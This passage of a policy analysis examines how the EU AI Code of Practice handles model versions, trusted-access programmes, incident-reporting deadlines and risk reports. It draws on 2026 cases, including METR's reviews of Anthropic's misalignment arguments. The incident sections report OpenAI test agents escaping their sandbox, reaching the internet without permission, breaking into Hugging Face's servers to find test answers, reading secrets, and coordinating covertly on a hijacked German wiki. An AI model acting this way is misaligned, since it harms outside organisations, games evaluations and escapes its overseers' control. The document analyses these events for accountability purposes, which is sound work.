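OpenAI's training summaries don't belong to the Code's safety rules, but they provide the best public evidence of where the company draws the line between one model and the next. They fit into the wider record as follows:

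| Release | Date | Main public documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Model card with a brief description of the training data |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Training summary dated 30 July 2026; "not a modification" |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Training summary dated 29 July 2026; "not a modification" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026, after a limited preview | System card; training summary found for Luna only |
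| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | 6 August 2026 | Separate system card for the update |
| GPT-6 Astra | Summary dated 2 September 2026 | Training summary; "not a modification" |

Like the GPT-5.2 summary, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) each apply to the named model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This wording closely follows the Commission's guidelines. OpenAI therefore appears to treat GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as three models. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 may be later versions of GPT-5.2, but the GPT-5.2 summary doesn't list the releases it covers.

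GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reported that Luna had a public summary but Sol did not. The group's page *GPT-5.6 Luna* adds that Terra had none either. The researchers suggested that Luna might be the base model for Sol, in which case one summary could be enough, but they planned to treat the two as separate models in future assessments.

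Another possible explanation is that Sol and Terra come from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.5, whose summary covers its later releases. Luna would be an odd base for the flagship, since it is the cheapest of the three and, according to OpenAI, smaller than GPT-5.5 Instant. If this explanation is right, the most prominent model of July 2026 was legally a version of the one from April, and OpenAI had to give the AI Office an updated Model Report, not a new one. This is a guess, and OpenAI could confirm it or rule it out with a sentence in each summary.

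The AI Accountability Lab found that Google used one document for a broad family of models, even where training had differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published a separate summary for each model in a family, which often revealed important differences, including different market placement dates. Separate summaries make it much easier to work out which deadlines apply to each release.

### What changed in the August update

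OpenAI's system cards contain more about safety testing than its training summaries do, but they are not Model Reports. They are public documents whose contents the company chooses. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI describes publishing them with "major releases". They don't show whether the company has updated its Model Report, or whether it thought it had to.

The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 is a good test of the Code's categories. According to OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received new versions of Sol and Luna, while ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions. Two versions with the same name were therefore on the market at once. A Model Report has to describe both and explain how their risks differ.

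OpenAI repeated much of its testing but kept its existing safeguards:

| Part of the safety case | What OpenAI did for the August versions |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Assessed both models again, at their highest reasoning effort |
| Risk levels under OpenAI's own framework | Kept "High" for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity, and below "High" for AI self-improvement |
| Harmful content, mental health, jailbreaks and factual errors | Ran new tests, with the models at their lowest reasoning settings |
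| Users under 18 | Published dedicated tests for the first time |
| Safeguards | Carried over the set described in the July system card |

The unchanged risk levels and safeguards suggest that OpenAI's risk justification still held, but the new version may still have required an updated report. Changes in capabilities, use and computing power at the time of use are all possible grounds for an update. OpenAI described the new version as "a more capable model", made it the default for free users and let paying users choose how much effort goes into an answer. OpenAI could also no longer have skipped a six-monthly report update on the grounds that the model hadn't changed.

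A Model Report update needs to compare the new versions with those the existing report describes. For harmful content and mental health, OpenAI compared the August versions with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. That comparison helps ChatGPT users judge whether their product has become safer. But if OpenAI's Model Report covered the July versions of GPT-5.6, these results couldn't show whether the report's justification still held.

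One result got worse. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new Sol's responses complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users and planned to investigate the discrepancy. It designed the tests around difficult cases, so the failure rate in normal use should be much lower. The Code lists public mental health among the risks to consider, so a signatory that had identified a systemic risk to it would have to decide whether the drop undermined its justification.

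The same tests show that a model's name is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score rose from 85.2% in the May version to 96.7% in the June version, a larger change than the drop that came with the move to GPT-5.6.

Even a change of hardware can be a borderline case. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the chip company Cerebras would offer Sol at up to 750 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The model would give the same answers, only faster. The Code lists greater speed of operation among the sources of systemic risk. Speed could matter if the risk justification assumed that defenders would have time to react to an automated cyberattack, but it would hardly matter if the justification was based on what the model knows about biology.

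### A less restricted version for vetted users

Companies also change who can use a model, and with which protections. Under a trusted-access programme, a company gives vetted users a model, or a version of it, that it doesn't offer to everyone. Security researchers, for instance, may need help with attack techniques that a public model refuses to discuss. OpenAI runs one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Since early May 2026, OpenAI has worked with European cyber agencies, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure to give them its most advanced models for cybersecurity.

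Under the Code, a version with fewer protections is still a version of the same model. The signatory has to include it in the Model Report and count its risks towards the model's total. Such a version will rarely qualify as similarly safe to the public one, because weaker protections are one of the differences covered by the third test in Appendix 2. The signatory could argue that vetting makes up for the missing filters, but it would need evidence that the vetting works.

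A simple calculation shows how much depends on that evidence. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for a serious cyberattack, and the public version's filters stop all but one. The company then offers a version without filters to vetted professionals. Fifty of the 100 apply, and the vetting rejects 98% of them, so one gets in and faces no further obstacle. The total doubles to about two attacks, one from each version. If the vetting rejects only 90%, five attackers get in. Testing the model itself wouldn't show which rejection rate is right.

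In its October 2026 recommendations on biological risk, GovAI found that providers have largely evaluated standard public releases, and that trusted-access programmes receive "less consistent attention" even though they may materially change a model's risks. The first of its five priorities is to evaluate the biological risks of those programmes. GovAI also notes that some of its recommendations would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

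The main argument for a lighter approach is that these programmes help defenders. If every new group of hospital or power-grid security staff had to wait for a full assessment, attackers might find the vulnerabilities first. But much of the evidence should already exist, because evaluators will normally have tested a version with few protections. They would still need to test the vetting, for example by having people apply under false identities, and check how easily someone could steal an approved user's account. That would take far less time than new capability tests.

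### Opening a restricted model to everyone

A company can also release a model to a small group of users first and then expand access. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI first offered the GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners and planned wider access later. The July release followed, and the updated models reached free users in August.

A limited preview can start the Code's deadlines. API access can count as placing a model on the market, and the Commission's examples set no minimum number of customers. If even one preview partner uses the model commercially in the EU, the Model Report is probably due at the preview, months before most people can try the model. If all the partners are outside the EU, the report is due when the model first reaches the EU market.

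The Code recognises restricted access as a safety measure and gives the example of expanding access gradually based on monitoring. Opening the model to everyone removes that protection. If the company's risk justification depended on restricted access, the company has to complete a new assessment and update the report before it widens access, even if the model is identical.

A company that already plans a wider release can avoid this work by justifying both stages in the original Model Report. For example, the company might write that it will open access after eight weeks if monitoring finds no successful misuse and external testers fail to break the new filters within 500 hours. If both conditions are met, the justification still holds and the wider release requires no update to the report. If the company instead opens access after three weeks because a competitor has released a similar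 model, the justification no longer covers the release, and the company has to complete the assessment first.

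## Incidents: the Hugging Face intrusion and the German wiki

Commitment 9 of the Code gives a company between 2 and 15 days to tell the AI Office about a serious incident involving its model, far less time than it would have to revise a Model Report. A difficult case for these rules arose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models under internal testing broke into another company's systems.

### What a company has to report

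The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

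The count starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The Code sets these deadlines in days, not business days, so weekends presumably count. It allows for "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's text, lists nine items a company must track and report. The initial report covers seven of them: the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, can follow later. If a company doesn't yet know something, it records the gap in the report and still meets the deadline.

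Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company can cover them in the reports on the first one. It has to keep its records for at least five years.

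Companies must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and business customers how to report them. A company that hasn't signed the Code only has to meet the Act's general standard of reporting "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

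An incident report describes an event, but it doesn't replace an update to the Model Report. In the update, the company has to show, using a new full risk assessment, that the model's risks are still acceptable despite the event. The same incident may also require the company to reassess its Framework. A company could therefore report an incident on time and still breach the Code by not updating its other documents.

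### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report followed on 26 August. Together they give this sequence:

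| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) start leaving messages for each other on an internal software service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team sees an agent doing so |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
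| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone or something has gained administrator-level control of the service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
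| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents also got into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

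An internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. Agents running on Sol did less, but one repeated the break-in on a different server and another copied private data into a public dataset. Both models ran with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their maximum capabilities. A second internal-only model was involved on 19 July, but only in the compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

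### Which deadline applied, and did OpenAI meet it?

The five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits best, because the Code expressly includes cyberattacks in that category. Nothing in the public accounts suggests a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which would have shortened the deadline to two days. OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement on Monday 20 July, so the initial report was due by Saturday 25 July.

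Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) both state that OpenAI did notify the AI Office. According to a Commission official, it did so before publishing the news. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, gave a different impression. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his complaint that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post".

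Both statements could be true. The AI Office may have kept the notification confidential, so that members of parliament found out when the public did. The official was also better placed to know what the Office had received. If OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told the Office before disclosing the incident publicly on 21 July, it notified the Office within about a day. It then had until 25 July to supply anything missing from the seven items.

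If OpenAI submitted its initial report on 21 July, intermediate reports were due by 18 August and 15 September. The due date of the final report depends on when OpenAI considered the incident resolved. On 26 August, some of its research was slowly resuming under new controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI could reasonably have treated the incident as unresolved at that point. If it considered the incident resolved that day, the final report was due by 25 October.

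OpenAI's public account shows what a root cause analysis might contain. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded some attempts to cheat by probing the test environment.

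A company could argue that it has to report a cyberattack, and so meet the five-day deadline, only if the attack also causes one of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers the harms in the other three rows of the deadline table but has no separate category for cybersecurity. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over other interpretations.

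OpenAI might have had to report even on that narrow reading. Its agents took over production servers and copied private code, which could count as serious harm to property. If the private data included personal data, the intrusion might also have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

But under the narrow reading, the five-day rule would rarely apply. The rule lists the theft of model weights, which usually harms nobody's health or property in the first five days, so the drafters must have expected companies to report it even without such harm. A signatory that wants to rely on the Code to show compliance would be unwise to ignore one of its deadlines just because the Act's definition is narrower.

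### The warning signs

OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The events of late May fit the Code's definition of a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Agents had reached the open internet, and some, in an unrelated project, had used other people's exposed login details to create a repository on Hugging Face. No known serious harm followed, but it easily could have.

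The alert of 27 June was probably a near miss too. Responders knew that agents in a hacking test were sending messages through a shared service and using it to move around the network, but they let the test continue.

The discovery on 5 July is harder to classify. By then, agents had gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which was arguably already a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day rule isn't limited to breaches of other companies' systems, and the Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models with access to sensitive resources. If the rule applied, OpenAI's initial report was due by 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

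OpenAI could reply that the damage was confined to a research environment and that no outsider had been harmed. A company whose test software crashes an internal service would normally call that an outage, not a serious incident. This argument is reasonable, and the AI Office would have found it hard to show that a report was compulsory. But writing one might have helped, because someone would have had to connect the outage with the alert in June and the observations in May to describe the chain of events. The leaders handling the outage had not made that connection.

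Companies don't have to report near misses to the AI Office, but they must consider them when identifying a model's risks. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the wider public in July, after the first warning signs. The internal model was comparable to Sol in scale and may well have been a "similar model" under the Code. If so, the risk assessment for Sol's release should have covered the events of May and June.

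Whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds to act depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. One team had seen agents reach the internet in May, but OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant when they responded to the July outage. The Code doesn't specify whether a team's knowledge counts as the company's. It should, because otherwise poor internal communication would reduce a company's duties. The Code also lists staff using internal reporting channels, and the company acting on their reports, as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

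### Did the intrusion undermine the report for GPT-5.6 Sol?

Sol was already on the market when OpenAI traced the intrusion. The versions of Sol that took part had fewer safeguards than the public one, but their risks count towards the model's total risk. OpenAI therefore had to consider whether its argument for accepting Sol's risks still held. The answer depends on that argument, which outsiders cannot check because the Model Report is not public.

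Suppose that OpenAI relied mainly on the protections around the public version. The evidence it published in August supports that argument fairly well:

- In a test designed after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.
- OpenAI's automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.
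- Its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

These results come from OpenAI itself, which improved its monitoring with hindsight. A hundredfold reduction can also leave a lot of risk. If an unprotected model tried to compromise infrastructure in 1 of every 50 very difficult hacking tasks, a protected one would do so in 1 of every 5,000, or 200 times in a million tasks. Ordinary users rarely set tasks like these, so the real figure should be far lower, but companies that build their own products on the model may not use ChatGPT's instructions or software.

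If OpenAI relied partly on Sol's good behaviour, the incident weakened the argument more. OpenAI identified four kinds of misbehaviour behind the intrusion: cheating on tasks, persisting with seemingly impossible ones, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The internal model did most of this, but Sol agents also used the message board. Some agents refused to join in, which suggests the models kept some restraint, but not enough to rely on.

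The incident also changed how older test results should be read. OpenAI wrote in July that the incident showed that capabilities measured in hacking tests carry over to the real world. This may undermine a safety argument that assumed high scores overestimate what a model could do against real targets. OpenAI had already rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity under its own framework, so the incident did not necessarily change the model's risk level.

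OpenAI probably owed the AI Office an updated Model Report. The original report's argument would still hold unchanged only if it had been unusually frank about the risks of internal testing. A signatory must find the risks of using a model acceptable, as well as the risks of selling it, and a Model Report has to cover a model's use in evaluating other models. Any claim that OpenAI's test environment would keep an unprotected Sol contained was no longer true after July.

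The Code required this update within a reasonable time from 20 July, with no fixed deadline. OpenAI took 37 days to publish its technical report, so it could easily have defended an update in early September. But OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna on 6 August. If that change was material, the updated report was due before the release, and OpenAI could hardly have left out an intrusion it had discovered 17 days earlier.

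### What the Code required for the internal-only model

By 28 July, the company had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It said it had never intended to release the model and that only a few staff had used it. The company therefore probably didn't need a separate Model Report. Some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, but a research prototype with a few users doesn't obviously qualify.

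Some commentators doubt that the rules apply to such a model. Constantin suggested in August that they might not, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from a testing environment. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported an argument from lawyers that the AI Act doesn't apply to testing because of its research exemption. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exception for real-world testing seems to be meant for planned trials, so an accidental escape doesn't fit it easily.

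Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Sol's involvement supports both conclusions. Sol was already on the market when it broke into at least one server and copied private data, so OpenAI had a reportable incident regardless of the research model's status. If the research model had acted alone, the harm to Hugging Face would have been almost the same, but OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

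There are three main arguments against such a large gap in the rules. First, the exemption covers testing, but the harm occurred outside the test. Second, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any research. Third, the exemption is meant to let companies experiment without having every experiment regulated, which doesn't require keeping quiet when an experiment damages someone else's systems.

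Another is that the Code also covers models that haven't been placed on the market. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to a recital, includes development before a model is placed on the market. The Framework must also take account of models that a company is developing or using. A signatory has therefore promised to track and report incidents during development, even if the Act alone would not require it. However, if the Act doesn't apply to a model, a signatory that failed to report an incident would have broken a voluntary commitment, and it isn't clear that the Commission could penalise the signatory.

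The third argument depends on how OpenAI trained the model, since the Commission counts everything from one pre-training run as a single model. OpenAI trained its research models in May and June through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour and is normally part of post-training. OpenAI says only that the main research model is comparable in scale to Sol, so the two may or may not share a pre-training run. If they do, the research model was legally a version of a model already on the market. Its risks would then count towards that model's total, and OpenAI would have to describe it in that model's report, because Measure 7.1 covers versions that are "used" as well as those on sale.

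The question is clearer for the other internal model. OpenAI says it belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training, which suggests that the two share a base. OpenAI's training summary for Astra is dated 2 September, so Astra's first Model Report was probably due at about that time. That report should cover what the other model did on 19 July. The Code requires companies to include particular records of a model's actions if they materially help readers understand a systemic risk, and records of that day's actions are highly relevant to the loss of human control.

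A shared pre-training run would still be an odd basis for deciding what companies report. Two research models could cause identical damage, but only one that shared its pre-training run with a commercial model would clearly fall under the rules. It would be better for the AI Office to issue guidance that companies must report any serious harm outside their own systems, whichever of their models caused it.

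### Other incidents from the same summer

On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its review had found more cases. Its models had used publicly exposed login details for four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and for a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI saw no evidence of wider damage to those services. It had to describe the use of the four accounts in its reports on the intrusion because it was part of the same chain of events. OpenAI could have added any cases from the other tests that were serious enough to report, but only if they were similar and fell within the same reporting period.

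An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer, according to Constantin. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Each incident also matters to the other company, because a competitor's model can count as similar. After July, any signatory whose model had comparable hacking ability had reason to check whether its own test environment had the same weakness. If the signatory found that weakness and its risk justification depended on the environment, it had to update its report even though its own models had caused no incident.

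In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. If OpenAI's account is right, the company probably didn't have to file one. If the researchers are right about an attempted attack that failed, the event was closer to a near miss, which doesn't require a report either.

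### The German wiki

The most disputed case involved a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI agents took it over for about two months and used it to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in ways nobody intended.

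Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report but would not say when. The Next Web, citing Reuters, treats the report as being about the wiki, whereas Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times mentions "an incident report from OpenAI" without specifying the incident. Regnier could have meant the one about Hugging Face, which would explain the contradiction, although he was answering questions about the wiki. The Next Web's version is more likely, but the public record is inconclusive.

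If OpenAI did file a report, its timeliness depends on when the company learned that its models were involved. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything publicly. If they found out on 10 August, for example, a report on a cybersecurity breach would have been due by 15 August, and one on serious harm to property by 25 August. A report filed in mid-August might have met both deadlines, but one filed only after the researchers published their findings in early September would have missed both. The filing date would largely settle whether the report was on time, and the Commission has no obvious security reason to withhold that date.

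It's also uncertain whether any deadline applied. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the wiki incident doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling an abandoned website with messages is hardly serious harm to property. The Next Web adds that nothing was stolen. The best argument for a duty to report is that taking over a website is a cybersecurity breach, but this depends on how the agents did it. If anyone could edit the wiki, the agents may not have broken through any protection.

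OpenAI may have decided that reporting was safer than relying on a narrow definition. Hennis points out that the Code makes this easier, because a recital states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company can therefore report a doubtful case without accepting that it had to. This is sensible because some unnecessary paperwork is better than a possible fine for failing to report.

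Hennis notes that the wiki could require changes to OpenAI's Model Reports and Framework even if it was only a near miss. Near misses also belong in a final incident report if they are connected to the incident. In both the wiki case and the Hugging Face intrusion, agents turned a service into an unauthorised message board. If both had the same cause, the AI Office should have learned about the wiki from OpenAI's follow-up reports on Hugging Face, even if OpenAI owed no separate report.

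The wiki incident also shows the limits of monitoring. Hennis argues that watching public forums, one of the Code's monitoring methods, could have found the agents' posts. But companies have to monitor a model only once it is on the market. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents ran on a released model or an internal one, so it is unclear whether the monitoring duty applied.

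### Did OpenAI revise its documents?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI updated a Model Report or its Framework under the Code after either incident. It may have done so, since it would have sent both documents to the AI Office confidentially.

OpenAI did announce changes that belong in a Framework. In July, it promised to review the incident under its public Preparedness Framework after completing its investigation. In August, it began requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It also set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, OpenAI introduced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster.

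If OpenAI's Framework described the old arrangements, these changes made it out of date, and OpenAI had to give the AI Office a new version with a changelog. The public announcements do not meet this requirement because OpenAI did not identify which passages of its Framework had changed.

The AI Office could check this through the incident reports. A company must state in its initial report what it has done or intends to do about the incident, and Regnier said in September that companies have to be "quite precise and accurate" about such measures. The Office could ask every company to also state there whether it will update a Model Report, and by when.

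## New information about an unchanged model: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

A Model Report can go out of date without any change to the model if an expert finds the company's argument weaker than the company thought. The most detailed public example comes from autumn 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's latest risk report. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but disagreed about why. It then found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

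The Code's six-monthly update doesn't apply to a model that hasn't changed. Whether Anthropic had to revise anything therefore depends on whether findings like METR's "materially undermine" a risk justification.

### What the risk reports are

Anthropic writes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy it rewrote in February 2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe as very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published its first full *Risk Report* (2026) in February and a second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Full reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic can also publish a shorter document in between, as it did in April with its *Alignment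 Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview.

A risk report covers catastrophic risks from all Anthropic's models as of a particular date. For the August report that date was 15 July, so the assessment was 30 days old when the report came out. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall.

Anthropic grades each threat in words. It raised two of the four grades in August, though neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The grade for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

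Anthropic supports that grade with eight claims, and most of the argument depends on three ideas. The models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour without anyone noticing. If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

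### How they relate to Model Reports

Anthropic appears not to have explained publicly how its risk reports relate to the Model Reports it owes the AI Office. A risk report could not serve as a Model Report on its own. It has no section on cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks the Code specifies. It also describes the whole company on a fixed date, whereas a Model Report has to justify releasing a particular model and is due by the day of release.

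The August risk report and the Model Report for Mythos 5 probably share a lot of material. The Code requires Anthropic to assess the risk of losing control of its models, and it would be strange for the company to give the public one argument about that risk and the AI Office another. If the Model Report contains much the same argument, METR's criticisms apply to both documents. But the overlap is an inference that only Anthropic and the AI Office can check.

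In its June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. This preference makes sense because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before anyone outside can use it. The Code partly accounts for this risk by covering internal use, but it still ties the safety documentation to a model.

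### An easy case: the classifier gap

The other grade Anthropic raised in August was for known chemical and biological weapons. The company did so after disclosing a gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests (ai.rud.is).

If the Model Report relied on that filter, this would be a clear ground for updating it under the Code. The model was the same, but a protection had not worked as described. Anthropic would have had a reasonable amount of time after discovering the gap to update the report, and it couldn't have delayed the correction just to include it in its next scheduled risk report. The public record doesn't show when Anthropic discovered the gap or what it told the AI Office.

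METR's reviews are harder to classify, because METR mostly disputed how much Anthropic's evidence proved.

### The October review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

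METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

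METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the February risk report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

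### The November assessment

METR published two documents on 5 November. The larger one estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models for free for the work.

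This was far deeper access than METR gets before a typical release. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model through its API and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had crossed any threshold in its policies.

The main benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared growth in that score since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

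| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last figure is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

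Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who could test only Anthropic's public models would have found less acceleration.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading in which the causes add together, AI contributed 0.8 times the old pace to the doubled pace, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace.

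Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it would not have settled the question.

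### How the August report described the acceleration

METR compared these findings with the August risk report in its second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of progress.

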